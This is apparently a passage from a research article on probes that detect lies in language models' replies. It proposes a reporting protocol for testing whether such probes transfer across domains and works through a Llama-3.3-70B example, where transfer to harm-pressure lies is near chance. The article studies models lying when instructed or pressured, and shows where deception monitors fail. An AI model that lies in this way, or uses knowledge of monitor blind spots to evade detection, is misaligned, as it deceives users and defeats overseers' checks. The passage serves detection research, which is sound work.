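More training data also has uneven effects. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 raised the in-domain AUROC of the probes with the fullest access to the model by 0.053 and lowered their transfer AUROC by 0.027 on average. Choosing the training size by in-domain score would therefore have produced a slightly worse detector, on average, for lies outside the training domain. But transfer improved in four of the 11 model and test set combinations, by up to 0.072, and declined in the other seven, by up to 0.157.

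### A short protocol

1. Before looking at any test score, write down the claim, the test sets and the score that would count as transfer, as Naboulsi did for invented citations.
2. Split the data by underlying fact, so that no statement appears in both training and test sets in different words.
3. Choose the layer, token, penalty, sign, scaling and threshold on the source data. If you also try a version that uses test data, report it on a separate line.
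4. Include a test set in which the most likely cue reverses, such as negated statements, and one from a domain that contributed no training data.
5. On each test set, report the scores of a text-only classifier transferred in the same way, a probe trained on that test set, and the model itself when asked. Add random directions for comparison.
6. Give the number of true and false examples, the AUROC, and the error rates at the threshold from step 3.
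7. List every test set separately, with the variation between repeated runs. Put any average after the individual scores.

### One result written out

The *Audits* study gives enough detail to fill in most of such a report for Llama-3.3-70B. The probe is a small neural network trained on 3,000 transcripts of instructed lies and honest replies. It uses the text of the exchange, the probabilities of the reply's tokens, and average activations at six depths. The researchers scaled its inputs with statistics from the source data. Its in-domain AUROC is 0.99, compared with about 0.87 for a version that uses only the text. The scores in the next table are averages over probe sizes and repeated runs.

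The chance range is the interval in which 95% of scores would fall if the probe were guessing. With m lies and n honest replies, it is approximately

0.5 ± 1.96 × √( (m + n + 1) / (12mn) )

| | Convincing game | Harm-pressure choice | Harm-pressure knowledge report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies / honest replies | 167 / 100 | 134 / 2,000 | 139 / 2,000 |
| AUROC of the transferred probe | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
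| AUROC of the transferred text-only version | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Chance range | 0.43–0.57 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.45–0.55 |
| AUROC of a probe trained on this set | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Lies and honest replies flagged at the source threshold | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The probe transfers partly to the convincing game, where the text alone accounts for most of its advantage over guessing. It doesn't detectably transfer to harm-pressure choices. On knowledge reports, it scores just above the chance range and barely better than the text-only version.

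The fifth row would show how much accuracy the probe loses in transfer. The loss is probably large, since Al Zami and colleagues' probes were nearly perfect on average on their own training datasets, which included these three. The last row would show whether the probe could work as an alarm. The researchers had labels for all three datasets, so they could have computed both rows without collecting more data.
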